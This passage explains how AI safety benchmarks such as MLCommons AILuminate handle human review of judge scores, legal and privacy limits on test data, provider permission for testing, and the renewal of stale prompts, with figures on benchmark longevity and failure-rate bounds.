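MLCommons plans a similar division of work for responses. Its automated judge will score most of them, and qualified people will review those with uncertain scores. According to MLCommons, other benchmarks usually keep a noisy score for such responses or quietly drop them. MLCommons also plans to track what share of the prompts in each category qualified reviewers have checked.

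In many countries it is a crime to possess or create sexual images of children, even to test a safety system, so a team can't collect them for its evaluation set. It can test whether a model refuses written requests for such material, as AILuminate does, but it needs legal advice on how to handle any response that complies.

Privacy rules restrict less extreme material too. Markov and colleagues could not share their test set of production traffic "for privacy and legal reasons", and Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use prompts from real users without their knowledge. A company can often search its own traffic under its privacy terms. An outside team may have to use public or donated conversations and ask experts to write a larger share of the set.

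Outside teams also need the model provider's permission to run the test. MLCommons notes that sending thousands of harmful prompts through an ordinary account would trigger a provider's abuse detection, so it has agreements with providers that authorise its tests.

### Replacing old prompts

Even a good set becomes less useful as developers train on its prompts and people find new ways to use chatbots. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, in which 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, partly because its official prompts are secret and it has others in reserve.

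MLCommons is still building a new system in 2026, which it will use to replace prompts when the data suggest they have stopped working. Signs include that the prompts no longer separate models, that scores are close to the maximum, or that results have become strongly correlated. After each change, the system will recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and the next group of writers will be asked to fill any gaps.

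Prompts that every model answers safely would probably be among the first removed. If they test for a rare and serious harm, the team should instead move them to a separate set and run them on every new model.

Zhu and colleagues tested automatic renewal on two older benchmarks by replacing the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the items. On one of them, the gap between the safest and least safe models grew from 54 percentage points to 57 with 20% replaced and 60 with 50% replaced. They don't report how diverse the updated sets were, so the replacements might have left some categories with fewer items.

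When the team replaces prompts, it is hard to tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the new prompts. To find out, the team can run the previous model on the new set. It should also draw a fresh random sample and cluster recent traffic each time it renews the set, since replacing prompts within the old categories won't reveal a new kind of harm.

In a category with only 60 prompts, holding some in reserve makes the failure rate estimate less precise. If the team keeps 20 unused, it has 40 left for scoring, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 4.9% to 7.2%.
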